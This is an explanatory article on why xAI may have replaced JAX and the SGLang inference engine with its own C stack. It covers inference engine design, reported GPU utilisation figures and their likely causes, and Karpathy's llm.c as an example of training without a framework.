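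The same JAX program can run on chips from different makers. Apple trains its models with AXLearn, a JAX-based framework that runs from one codebase on GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Fast kernels usually still need work for each chip. xAI trains on Nvidia hardware, so this portability is of little use to it unless it starts buying other chips.

In return, JAX users lose sight of some of what the machine is doing. XLA controls where arrays are stored in memory and when that memory is freed, so a small change to the model can make a program run out of memory for reasons that are hard to find in the Python code. XLA also sets the order of data transfers and arithmetic. An engineer can rearrange the code and set compiler options to try to make a particular transfer overlap with a particular multiplication, but then has to check a recording of the run to see whether it worked.

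Layout mistakes can also be hard to notice. GSPMD inserts extra communication wherever two layouts don't match, so any set of annotations produces a correct program, and the only symptom of a mistake may be a slow run. JAX's explicit mode catches many of these mismatches by raising an error. Users also depend on the compiler being correct, and an XLA bug degraded some of Anthropic's model output in 2025.

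Compile time is a smaller problem. Even a long compilation hardly matters in a run that lasts weeks, and JAX can store the compiled program on disk so that it doesn't have to compile it again when the run restarts after a hardware failure. Researchers notice compile time more, because they have to wait for it whenever an experiment changes the model or the size of an array. C++ and CUDA code needs compiling too, but engineers can compile most of it before they reserve any GPUs.

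## What did SGLang do for xAI?

Lianmin Zheng and Ying Sheng, who started SGLang with other university researchers in 2023, later joined xAI and brought the software with them. In August 2024, Zheng and a colleague, Saeed Maleki, rebuilt the inference software for the Grok-2 models on SGLang in three days. Igor Babuschkin, then at xAI, announced that Grok-2 mini had become twice as fast overnight and that xAI could serve the full Grok-2, which needed more than one machine, at a reasonable speed. VentureBeat's *Grok-2 gets a speed bump after developers rewrite code in three days* quotes his announcement.

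Babuschkin added that both models had become slightly more accurate. He didn't explain why, but a new engine doesn't change a model's weights, so the old engine had probably computed something less precisely. The old engine was presumably the custom inference stack that xAI had described in 2023. If so, xAI replaced in-house code with an open-source engine in 2024, the opposite of what Musk announced in 2026. Two engineers can hardly double the speed of a well-tuned system in three days, so the old code was probably much slower than it could have been.

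xAI's use of SGLang then grew. In December 2024 the company released an image generator that produces pictures token by token. Zheng wrote that this made it easy to move to SGLang, according to SuperX, a site that collects posts from X. Sheng, in *Efficient LLM Inference with SGLang*, a 2025 talk, said that SGLang served both production and research at xAI, on more than 100,000 GPUs. When xAI released Grok-2's weights, its instructions, in xAI's *Grok 2*, were for SGLang. The files take up about 500 gigabytes. The suggested command converts the weights to 8 bits, which should leave each of eight GPUs with about 31 gigabytes of them.

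Sheng left xAI in August 2025 and that December announced RadixArk, a company started by SGLang developers. In January 2026 Zheng was still recruiting for xAI's kernel team, and promised applicants a chance to show Musk how to write efficient GB300 kernels in PTX, Nvidia's assembly-like language. So xAI was already working on very low-level code for the GB300 before the rewrite, which probably began a few months later. Zheng has since moved to Meta. Losing both creators may have made SGLang less attractive to xAI, but Musk hasn't given that as a reason.

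SGLang's README still listed xAI first among its users in September 2026, though such lists easily go out of date. The version xAI used may have differed from the public one. SGLang publishes a guide for companies that keep a private copy with confidential code and regularly merge in changes from the public version. The guide doesn't name xAI, but the company would have needed a similar setup for models whose design it keeps secret.

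### From prompt to answer

An inference engine handles each request in two phases. During prefill, it runs the whole prompt through the model at once and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces one more token per pass. Attention uses two sets of numbers computed for each token in every layer, called keys and values. The engine stores them for earlier tokens in the KV cache.

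The size of the cache depends on the model's shape. The Grok-1 code has 64 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token needs

$$2 \times 64 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 262{,}144 \text{ bytes} = 256 \text{ KiB}$$

where the first 2 counts keys and values. A full Grok-1 context of 8,192 tokens takes up 2 GiB. Grok 4.5 accepts up to 500,000 tokens. xAI hasn't published its shape, but with Grok-1's, a single text of that length would need about 131 gigabytes, nearly half the memory of a GB300 GPU. This is one reason newer models compress the cache.

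Prefill uses a GPU well because the GPU uses each weight it reads from memory for thousands of prompt tokens, while in decoding it uses each weight for only one token per request. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes to read and two operations to use, or one operation per byte. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second and can do 990 trillion operations a second, so it could do almost 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. With a single request, its matrix units would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. The batch has to reach about 300 requests before the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, or about 1,200 for a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a quarter of its experts, as Grok-1 does.

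Batching doesn't reduce the time spent reading the KV cache, since each request has its own. Long texts therefore tend to slow decoding, unless the model reads only part of the cache, as DeepSeek-V4 does. LMSYS, the non-profit that hosts SGLang, found that DeepSeek-V4's decoding on B200 GPUs slowed only from 199 to 180 tokens a second as the text grew from 4,000 to 900,000 tokens.

Larger batches also make each user wait longer for the next token. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis measured this with the model DeepSeek R1 on B200 GPUs (*SGLang 0.5.6 on B200 DeepSeek R1 FP4*). With 4 requests at a time, each user received 108.5 tokens a second and each GPU handled 907. With 128 requests, each user received 18.6 and each GPU handled 5,145. The figures per GPU evidently include prompt tokens. A company serving a model has to choose a balance between speed for each user and throughput per GPU.

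Requests arrive at different times, and some answers are a hundred times as long as others, so SGLang uses continuous batching, which removes finished requests from the batch after every step and adds waiting ones. Without it, a short answer would keep its place in the batch until the longest one was done. SGLang can also split a long prompt into chunks, so that one user's prefill doesn't delay everyone else's next token.

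The length of an answer isn't known in advance. If the engine reserved 2 GiB for every Grok-1 request, a 500-token exchange would use only 125 MiB of it. Paged memory, which the rival open-source engine vLLM made popular, avoids this waste by allocating small blocks as the text grows. The blocks needn't be next to each other, so an engine can fit more requests into the same memory.

### A tree of shared prompts

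Before SGLang, most engines deleted a request's KV cache as soon as they finished answering it. But many requests begin the same way. Every conversation with a chatbot may start with the same instructions from the developer, and each new message is sent along with the conversation so far. *SGLang* (2023), the paper that introduced the engine, proposed keeping the cache of past requests in a tree and searching it for the beginning of each new prompt. This technique is called RadixAttention, after the radix tree, a data structure in which texts with the same beginning share a branch.

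Suppose a chatbot has 2,000 tokens of standard instructions. User A adds a 5,000-token report and a 100-token question, and gets a 300-token answer. The tree now has one branch of 7,400 tokens. User B then asks an unrelated 200-token question. The engine matches the first 2,000 tokens of B's prompt to the existing branch, splits the branch at that point and adds B's question as a new branch. When A asks a 100-token follow-up question, the engine finds all 7,400 earlier tokens in the tree.

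| Request | Tokens in the prompt | Found in the tree | Left to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first question | 7,100 | 0 | 7,100 |
| B's question | 2,200 | 2,000 | 200 |
| A's follow-up | 7,500 | 7,400 | 100 |

The engine skips 9,400 of 16,800 prompt tokens, a hit rate of 56 per cent. The match has to start at the first token, because each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. If the standard instructions began with the current time, the engine could reuse almost nothing from one minute to the next.

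When memory runs short, SGLang deletes the end of the branch that has gone unused for longest, unless a running request needs it, so shared beginnings survive longest. The engine can also serve requests with the longest match to cached text first. The *SGLang* paper proves that this order gives the best possible cache hit rate for a fixed batch of requests, provided the cache can hold the longest of them. If new requests keep arriving, this order could leave an unusual prompt waiting indefinitely, a problem the paper left for later work.

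In the paper's tests, SGLang handled up to 6.4 times as many tasks per second as earlier systems and cut waiting time by up to a factor of 3.7. The tests ran mostly on A10G GPUs with 24 gigabytes of memory, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Cache hit rates ranged from 50 to 99 per cent. Some of the gain came from other features, such as producing several tokens at once where a required format allowed only one continuation. There was almost no gain in chats with long answers, because decoding took most of the time. When there was nothing to reuse, managing the tree took only 0.2 of 74.3 seconds, so there was little reason to switch it off.

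Those comparisons are now out of date. The paper used an older version of vLLM because newer ones had already begun to adopt RadixAttention, and this kind of caching has since become standard. For xAI, it helps a great deal with a coding agent that sends its whole history back at every step, but little with a reasoning model that writes long answers to short questions.

Caching gets harder when a company runs many copies of a model, because a request may reach a copy that has not processed its prompt before. SGLang's router tracks which copy probably holds which text. In one test Sheng presented, sending requests to each copy in turn gave a cache hit rate of 20 per cent and a speed of 82,665 tokens a second. With the cache-aware router, the hit rate was 75 per cent and the speed nearly doubled to 158,596 tokens a second.

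### How Python keeps up with the GPU

Between decoding steps, the CPU takes in new requests, searches the tree, allocates memory, checks which answers have ended and sends finished tokens to users. Sheng warned that an unoptimised engine can waste more than half its time on this work. Zheng wrote in November 2025 that, while developing SGLang, he had probably spent more time on CPU overhead than on GPU kernels.

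SGLang solved this by having the scheduler prepare the next step while the GPU computes the current one. The scheduler starts before the current step's output is available, so SGLang checks for finished answers one step late and sometimes computes an extra token, which it discards. LMSYS's *SGLang v0.4* (2024) reported 1.1 times the previous throughput, and a recording of the GPU's activity showed no gaps between steps.

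SGLang also uses CUDA graphs, an Nvidia feature that records a series of kernel launches and replays them with a single command, so Python doesn't have to launch hundreds of kernels one by one. At 108.5 tokens a second per user, a step takes about nine milliseconds, which is usually long enough for Python to prepare the next one. Python can still fall behind when steps are shorter or the work is irregular. In late 2025 the cloud company Modal described three cases in which it had worked with SGLang's developers to stop the CPU from delaying the GPU.

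Much of SGLang is already low-level code:

| Part | Main language |
|---|---|
| Web server, scheduler and cache tree | Python |
| Descriptions of models | Python, using PyTorch, which has a C++ core |
| Kernels for matrix multiplication and attention | CUDA C++, and Triton, a Python-like language that compiles to GPU code |
| Router between copies of a model | Rust |
| Transfers of KV cache between machines | Mostly C++ libraries |

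Many of the fastest kernels SGLang uses come from other projects. LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* (2025) names DeepGEMM, FlashInfer and CUTLASS, all of which xAI could also call from C++. A rewrite mainly removes the Python scheduler and model descriptions. If the scheduler already runs while the GPU is computing, replacing it with C can't save much time on large batches, though it may on small ones.

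A replacement could also be much smaller than SGLang, which had about 300,000 lines of code in late 2025. SGLang's developers wrote Mini-SGLang, a teaching version of the core in about 5,000 lines, and reported nearly the same speed in basic tests. Much of the remaining code lets SGLang run many models and support chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and others. xAI needs to support only its own models, mostly on Nvidia chips.

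### Serving one model from a whole rack

Prefill and decode suit different arrangements of GPUs because prefill needs arithmetic, while decode needs memory speed and large batches. A long prefill also interrupts answers being generated on the same GPUs. SGLang can therefore run the two on separate groups of GPUs. The prefill group processes the prompt and sends the resulting KV cache to the decode group, which generates the answer. For a full Grok-1 context, the cache is 2 GiB and takes about 21 milliseconds to send over an 800-gigabit network card, or 2.4 milliseconds over NVLink.

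The transfer gets complicated when the two groups divide the model differently, because each piece of the cache has to arrive in the right place. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* describes an error of this kind in SGLang. In a test with 127,500 tokens of shared text, the model found only 2 of 128 hidden facts before the error was fixed and all 128 afterward. The faulty version would still have looked fast in a speed test.

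SGLang also uses expert parallelism, which spreads a model's experts over many GPUs. Each GPU holds only a few experts and receives tokens for them from many users, so it can use each weight for many tokens after reading it once. The GPUs must constantly exchange tokens, which suits a rack of 72 GPUs joined by NVLink, and SGLang overlaps part of this communication with computation.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that SGLang, using both techniques on a GB200 rack, processed 26,156 prompt tokens and generated 13,386 answer tokens per second per GPU, 3.8 and 4.8 times its speeds on H100s. Part of the gain came from narrower number formats. With 16-bit attention and 8-bit experts, SGLang processed 18,471 prompt tokens and generated 9,087 answer tokens per second per GPU.

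LMSYS's *Unlocking 25x Inference Performance with SGLang on NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2026) reports a 25-fold gain for the GB300 over the H200, an older Nvidia GPU. LMSYS measured the H200 at a point where each user gets 50 tokens a second, and noted that the H200 performs much better without that requirement. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) reports a 1.53-fold gain for the GB300 over the GB200 with very long prompts.

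Software changes alone can also greatly increase throughput within weeks. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports about 11,200 tokens a second per GPU in June 2026, against 2,200 when the model came out in April, both at roughly 50 tokens a second per user. Only the June figure includes speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Without speculative decoding, throughput increased by a factor of 2.1 at 40 tokens a second per user. The developers fused kernels, planned memory more accurately to fit larger batches, and fixed bugs. A one-line correction to a number format raised the share of predicted tokens that the large model accepted from 57 to 70 per cent in one run.

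The newest results come from recorded sessions of coding agents. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 NVL72*, which covers runs up to October 2026, reports 55,496 tokens a second per GPU for SGLang at 75 tokens a second per user. According to SemiAnalysis, most of each request in these sessions comes from the cache, so the GPUs compute only a fraction of the tokens counted.

| Published | GPU | Model | Workload | Tokens per second per GPU |
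|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GB200 | DeepSeek V3/R1 | 2,000-token prompts | 26,156 in prefill, 13,386 in decode |
| February 2026 | GB300 | DeepSeek R1 | 128,000-token prompts | 226 |
| June 2026 | GB300 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 8,192-token prompts, 1,024-token answers | About 11,200 |
| October 2026 | GB200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Coding agents, mostly cached text | 55,496 |

The highest figure is about 250 times the lowest, mostly because the workloads differ. If Musk said that xAI's engine is several times faster than SGLang, the claim would mean little without the prompt length, the speed per user and the share of cached text.

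SGLang isn't always the fastest engine. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis found that the most competitive setups for DeepSeek V4 Pro used Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM on the GB300 and vLLM on the GB200. Like SGLang, vLLM is largely written in Python, so the scheduler's language evidently didn't determine these results.

SGLang could also have handled Grok 4.8's size. In July 2026, SGLang supported Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on the day the model was released, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). Many of SGLang's assumptions didn't hold for Kimi K3. For example, most of the model's attention layers keep a running summary that they overwrite as they read, instead of a cache that grows with the text. Engineers from Nvidia and Moonshot AI, the model's developer, helped adapt SGLang. xAI gets less of this outside help because it can't share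 a secret architecture with an open-source community.

Little is known about how fast xAI's own service ran on its old software. In July 2026, 华尔街见闻's *马斯克Grok重回牌桌！新模型性能追平Opus更快还更省，Token直接砍到1/4* reported that Grok 4.5 produced up to 80 tokens a second and that optimised inference software, not yet in use, might double that speed. The new software may have been an early version of the C engine or an improved SGLang.

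### Generating rollouts

SGLang also generates rollouts for reinforcement learning. It normally has to empty its KV cache whenever the training framework loads new weights, because the old keys and values no longer match the model. Between updates, it can reuse the cached prompt across the several attempts that most methods generate for each task. For 16 attempts at a task with a 4,000-token prompt, SGLang can process 4,000 prompt tokens instead of 64,000.

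Some companies alternate between training and inference on the same GPUs, so the inference engine has to release its memory before each training phase and reclaim it afterwards. Sheng's 2025 list of planned work included this, along with faster weight transfer and support for methods that continue generation during training.

Several open-source frameworks use SGLang in this way, including slime, veRL and AReaL. SGLang (2025) lists the Chinese models GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 among the results of such work. It also describes a mode that gives the same output however requests are batched, which allowed slime to repeat a training run exactly. Miles, a newer framework for large mixture-of-experts models, combines SGLang with a modified version of Megatron, Nvidia's PyTorch-based training software. LMSYS reports that, for the model Inkling, Miles replays SGLang's choice of experts during training,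 which reduces the mismatch between SGLang and Megatron.

These frameworks usually train with PyTorch, but xAI trained with JAX, so its engineers probably had to write their own connection to SGLang and convert the weights to SGLang's layout after every update. For a model the size of Grok 4.8, the weights take up five terabytes at 16 bits. SGLang has a JAX-based version, but it runs on Google's TPUs. On Nvidia GPUs, xAI would have had to implement every model twice, in JAX for training and in PyTorch for inference. Both versions of each new kind of layer would have had to give nearly the same numbers.

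## Was JAX the cause of xAI's low GPU utilisation?

JAX was probably only part of the cause. JAX programs elsewhere have reached 40 to 55 per cent MFU (the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that a model uses) on Nvidia GPUs, so the framework alone doesn't explain xAI's figure of about 11 per cent. xAI's own JAX software may still have been slow. Idle chips, the design of the models and the loss of experienced staff are other likely causes.

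### The Nicolls memo

Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's senior vice president for Starlink, became president of xAI in spring 2026. In a memo to staff, he called the training performance of the company's chips "embarrassingly low" and said xAI planned to improve it significantly within two months, according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. Musk announced the nearly finished C stack on 28 May, so the rewrite may have been part of that plan.

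Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information that xAI's MFU had been around 11 per cent in the weeks before her article, citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. She put xAI's fleet at about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. A researcher at a rival company told her that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to pass 40 per cent, but that 11 per cent was appallingly low. Business Insider's article gives no utilisation figure.

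A GPU can be in use around the clock at 11 per cent MFU if it spends most of its time waiting for memory or for data from other GPUs. Even a well-tuned run usually leaves more than half of the GPU's peak computing speed unused. Some later articles misread the 11 per cent as the share of GPUs in use. Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, for example, converted it into roughly 60,000 working GPUs.

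Mujtaba also mentions a target of 50 per cent, without a date or a source. If xAI did set that target, it was aiming higher than most of its competitors. The same article credits Meta with 43 per cent and Google with 46 per cent. Meta's figure matches a result published in 2024 for training Llama 3 on 8,192 GPUs, and Google's matches one published in 2022 for training PaLM on TPUs. Both results describe single training runs, not either company's whole fleet in 2026.

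### The SemiAnalysis post

After Musk's announcement in May, SemiAnalysis wrote on X that the biggest customer for JAX on Nvidia GPUs had dropped it. PulseAugur's *xAI's Grok framework replaces NVIDIA JAX GPUs for major customer* reproduces the opening of the post. SemiAnalysis wrote that the MFU of xAI's JAX stack was "reportedly" less than 10 per cent, but didn't say whose report it meant. The figure could be a separate measurement or a loose version of the one in the memo.

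*xAI and 10X Training* (Costello, 2026) estimates utilisation at less than 8 per cent, but only by working backwards from Musk's forecast of a tenfold gain. All the public estimates may therefore come from one measurement and one forecast. Costello's company, Ceramic, sells its own training stack.

According to SemiAnalysis, xAI had been the main focus of Nvidia's JAX team, which worked "996" (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week) on it. gentic.news' *xAI Drops JAX, Builds Custom C Training Framework After <10% MFU*, a machine-written summary of the post, gives the period as two years. It also lists GPT-4 among models trained with JAX, although OpenAI uses PyTorch, so its details are not very reliable. If Nvidia's engineers did spend two years on xAI's software, neglect can't have been the problem. Either the faults were hard to fix within JAX, or they lay in other parts of xAI's systems. No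 JAX or Nvidia engineer seems to have replied publicly.

SemiAnalysis also wrote that xAI would rather "vibe code" a C framework with Grok Build, the company's coding tool. Vibe coding means having an AI write a program from loose instructions. The phrase reads like mockery, and Musk's post on 28 May didn't mention Grok Build. xAI's engineers very likely used AI to write some of the code, as engineers at other leading labs do, but SemiAnalysis's remark is weak evidence that Grok Build wrote the stack.

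All these figures are for training. SGLang is an inference engine, so a low training MFU is not a reason to drop it. Neither Musk nor any of these reports explains why xAI did.

### One run or the whole fleet?

It isn't clear whether the 11 per cent figure describes a single training run or an average over all of xAI's GPUs. This matters because faster training software doesn't raise the utilisation of idle GPUs. If xAI's runs reached 33 per cent MFU but only a third of its GPUs were training at any moment, the fleet average would be 11 per cent, even though xAI's training software was only a little worse than its rivals'.

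Palazzolo's explanation fits an average better. She described training as "bursty", with GPU use jumping, then falling while researchers study the results and decide what to try next. Those pauses lower a fleet's average, but not the MFU of a run in progress. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a short summary of The Information's reporting, adds that some teams reran completed tests to improve their usage figures, which suggests that managers were tracking each team's GPU use.

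Idle or misused chips were still a concern after the new training stack came into use. In November Musk warned engineers that wasting GPUs was a firing offence, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). By then SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting out AI computing capacity.

There is also evidence that Palazzolo's number described individual training runs. Nicolls complained specifically about training performance, SemiAnalysis attributed its figure to the JAX stack, and the 40 per cent that the rival researcher mentioned is typical of individual runs. Still, an average seems more likely, because Palazzolo gave one number for a company that, by Musk's account in April, was training seven models at once. If the average also covered GPUs that were generating rollouts, it would have been low with any framework, since producing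 text token by token leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused.

### How JAX performs on Nvidia GPUs elsewhere

*AXLearn* (2025), a paper on Apple's JAX-based training framework, has the most useful comparison. Apple's engineers trained the same models with several frameworks on identical hardware. The JAX column below covers AXLearn and Google's MaxText, except in the last row, which covers only AXLearn. Megatron is Nvidia's PyTorch-based software, and the last column shows results for PyTorch's own fully sharded data parallelism.

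| Model | GPUs | JAX | Megatron | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 256 H100s | 54–55% | 45% | 30% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 512 H100s | 39–40% | 47% | 35% |
| Qwen 3, 30 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 512 B200s | 19% | 20% | Not tested |

On the smaller Llama model, JAX was clearly the fastest. On the larger one, AXLearn took about 18 per cent longer per step than Megatron. Apple's engineers attributed the gap to PyTorch's finer control over the order of operations. On the Blackwell chips, the two were almost level. Nvidia's JaxPP reached about 46 per cent MFU on H100s, and xAI said in 2023 that it had kept MFU high with JAX. A JAX program on Nvidia hardware can evidently reach several times xAI's 11 per cent.

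But these tests used at most 1,024 Nvidia GPUs. Apple's engineers also report 37.6 per cent for a JAX run on 32,768 chips, but that run used Google's TPUs, for which Google designed XLA. No comparable result seems to exist for JAX on tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs. xAI may have had problems at that scale that couldn't have appeared in Apple's GPU tests, particularly if it used pipelines.

Published results for other frameworks are mostly in the same range. Lambda, a cloud company, says large production runs usually reach an MFU of 35 to 45 per cent. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports about 54 per cent with Megatron for a 405-billion-parameter model trained in 16-bit precision on up to 2,304 H100s. Costello says Ceramic has exceeded 80 per cent on B200s, but his example is an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, which involves no traffic between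 servers.

Tuning also changes a framework's MFU a great deal. Patel and Nishball describe a benchmark in which software improvements alone raised Megatron's MFU from 34 to 54 per cent on the same 128 H100s during 2024. Nvidia's engineers had written better kernels and collectives, some in libraries that XLA can also call. Tuning can therefore affect MFU more than the choice between JAX and Megatron did in Apple's tests.

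### Scale and the network

Very large runs usually lose some efficiency because more GPUs have to exchange data and a fault in one can delay the rest. Much smaller runs can lose efficiency too. In tests by the Kempner Institute at Harvard, the best MFU fell from 57.8 per cent on one H200 to 32.7 per cent on 32, with the steepest drop when a run first had to use the network between servers.

Good software can hide much of this traffic. *MegaScale* (2024), a paper on ByteDance's training system, reports 55.2 per cent of peak for a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs of an older Nvidia generation, about 14 percentage points more than Megatron. Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,000 H100s reached 41 per cent, according to Patel and Nishball, and 38 per cent when Meta trained on long texts. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports 23 per cent for a 60-billion-parameter model on 6,144 H100s. That system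 used PyTorch, so low utilisation at scale is not unique to JAX.

Runs on more than 100,000 GPUs may be harder still, but they are probably well below the physical limits on scale. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates that, in a three-month training run, moving data begins to reduce utilisation significantly above about 10²⁸ operations. A GB300 GPU can do about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If all 220,000 GB300s in Musk's May post trained one model for three months at 40 per cent MFU, they would do about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations, a sixth of that threshold. If scale did lower xAI's utilisation, the cause was more likely its software or its network than an unavoidable limit. In that case a better stack could help, but so might better-tuned JAX code.

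### Mixed and unreliable chips

The Tom's Hardware article *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* attributes the low utilisation to the hardware, citing a report by the South Korean bank Mirae Asset Securities. xAI assembled its first large data centre, Colossus 1, so quickly that it combined about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. In a training run that spans all of them, the faster chips finish each step early and wait for the slower ones.

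This could explain only a small part of the gap. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 and differs mainly in its memory, so only the 20,000 GB200s would have to wait. If they all ran at an H100's speed, the cluster would lose about 12 per cent of its combined peak, and a run at 40 per cent MFU would fall to 35 per cent. xAI could also have avoided the loss by giving the GB200s separate jobs.

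The timing is another problem for this explanation. According to Tom's Hardware, xAI was already training on the newer Colossus II, where all the chips are Blackwells, by early April. The Information's article was out by 1 May, so its "recent weeks" probably fell largely after xAI had begun moving its training to Colossus II.

Hardware faults in Blackwell racks also reduce a fleet's average utilisation, because GPUs sit idle during repairs and then have to repeat lost work. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a very large training run on the GB200 version. The copper NVLink connections inside the racks often failed, and the tools for finding the faults were immature. Nvidia and its customers had presumably fixed some of these problems by spring 2026, and switching from Python to C would not repair connections that still failed.

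### Model design

Mixture-of-experts models tend to have lower MFU than models in which every token uses every weight. In Apple's tests, JAX and Megatron both reached only about 20 per cent on a mixture-of-experts model. Ceramic also gives 20 per cent as typical of mixture-of-experts training in 8 bits, compared with 40 per cent for other runs, because the 8-bit peak is twice as high. xAI's Grok-1 was a mixture-of-experts model, and its successors probably are too.

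Costello gives an example of why experts use a GPU inefficiently. A matrix multiplication on current chips needs at least about 256 tokens to run efficiently. If each GPU processes 128 tokens at a time and each expert receives one token in 32, an expert gets only four tokens from each GPU. Expert parallelism can pool the tokens from all 72 GPUs in a rack, which gives each expert 288, just enough, but the GPUs then have to exchange far more data.

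A larger batch would raise MFU, but beyond a certain size it adds little to what the model learns in each step. Costello argues that managers who demand a high MFU push engineers to use batches so large that most of the extra arithmetic is wasted. xAI's low MFU could therefore be partly due to a sensible choice of batch size.

Ordinary causes could explain the figure without any fault specific to JAX. If xAI was training mixture-of-experts models at 20 per cent MFU and its GPUs were training 55 per cent of the time, average MFU over all hours would be 11 per cent. But if the figure below 10 per cent covered only runs in progress, xAI's software was only about half as efficient as the JAX and Megatron programs in Apple's test.

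### Lost experience

xAI lost many of the people who might have improved its JAX code. Kyle Kosic, a co-founder who oversaw infrastructure, left for OpenAI in mid-2024, according to Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*. Eight more co-founders left between January 2026 and the Nicolls memo. Devendra Chaplot, whom the memo put in charge of pretraining, had joined only the month before.

Software that already works doesn't slow down when engineers leave. But xAI was moving to new chips and larger models, and each change meant choosing a new way to divide the work and probably writing new kernels. Engineers who knew the old code could have done this faster than newcomers.

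Musk had already written in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up" (Fortune, 2026). Nicolls put Daniel Dueri, a director of software engineering at SpaceX, in charge of the compute infrastructure. Even if JAX wasn't the main bottleneck, the SpaceX engineers who joined the rewrite may have found it easier to write new software in C and C++ than to learn to tune a JAX system after many of its builders had left.

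## What has to be written to replace JAX and SGLang?

The arithmetic of a language model takes little code. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote llm.c, which trains GPT-2 in C and CUDA without a framework. Its simplest version runs on a CPU and is about 1,000 lines long. Most of xAI's work probably went into things llm.c doesn't do, such as dividing a model among racks of GPUs, carrying on after a GPU fails, and serving many users at once. xAI hasn't described its code, so the parts below are those any such system needs.

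### Training GPT-2 without a framework

Karpathy started llm.c because PyTorch's compiler gave him errors that he couldn't trace. In his talk *llm.c's Origin and the Future of LLM Compilers*, he described the jobs PyTorch had done for him, which his own code then had to do. JAX does the same jobs for its users.

| Job of the framework | Replacement in llm.c |
|---|---|
| Arrays with several dimensions | Plain lists of numbers, with code that works out where each entry is |
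| Gradients | A handwritten backward function for each layer |
| Number formats | A choice for each array, with explicit conversions |
| Fused kernels | Kernels that programmers fuse by hand |
| Memory management | One plan, fixed when the program starts |
| Use of several GPUs | Code that starts the processes, connects them and calls Nvidia's NCCL library |

For *llm.c*, Karpathy kept a PyTorch version of the model to check the C version against. A test described in the README compares the two versions' outputs and loss, then runs ten training steps and compares the losses again. xAI could have used its JAX code in the same way.

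In mid-2024 llm.c was about 7 per cent faster than the development version of PyTorch. On the largest GPT-2, with 1.6 billion parameters, Karpathy found it 20 per cent faster, with 30 per cent lower memory use, though he wasn't sure he had fully tuned the PyTorch version. That run took 24 hours on one H100 server, cost about 600 dollars and reached almost 50 per cent MFU. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, took 90 minutes on eight older A100s (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). The whole program was then about 4,000 lines long.

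The work on llm.c took a few people a few months, with smaller contributions from dozens of others. AI coding tools would shorten that today. But llm.c was fast only for GPT-2, and Karpathy warned that training a different model would require changing a lot of code. He went back to PyTorch for his next project, nanochat, which has about 8,000 lines of code, mostly Python (Willison, 2025). By January 2026, nanochat could beat the original GPT-2's score in about three hours on eight H100s (Willison, 2026). That is an eighth of the time llm.c took, and most of the gain probably came from better model designs and training methods, which are easier to try in Python.

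### One layer, forward and backward

In *train_gpt2.c*, the CPU version, each layer of the model is a series of ten function calls, and its backward pass is ten more in reverse order. Karpathy worked out the backward functions with pen and paper, whereas JAX would derive them automatically.

Layer normalisation is a good example. It takes the $C$ numbers that describe a token, shifts them to an average of zero and scales them to a standard deviation of one. Then it multiplies each by a learned weight $w_i$ and adds a learned offset $b_i$:

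$$n_i = s\,(x_i - \mu), \qquad y_i = w_i n_i + b_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the inputs $x_i$, and $s$ is one divided by their standard deviation. (The code adds a tiny constant to the variance so that it never divides by zero.)

In the backward pass, the function receives $g_i$, the rate at which the loss changes with each output $y_i$. The gradient for the offset is $g_i$ and the gradient for the weight is $g_i n_i$, both summed over all tokens. The inputs are harder, because raising one input also changes the average and the standard deviation, and so every output. Differentiating gives

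$$\frac{\partial n_j}{\partial x_i} = s\left(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{C} - \frac{n_i n_j}{C}\right)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same and 0 otherwise. The $1/C$ comes from the average and the last term from the standard deviation. Multiplying by $h_j = w_j g_j$ and adding up over all $j$ gives the gradient for an input:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = s\left(h_i - \overline{h} - n_i\,\overline{hn}\right)$$

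The bars mean averages over the $C$ numbers. Karpathy's function has one loop that calculates the two averages and another that calculates the gradients.

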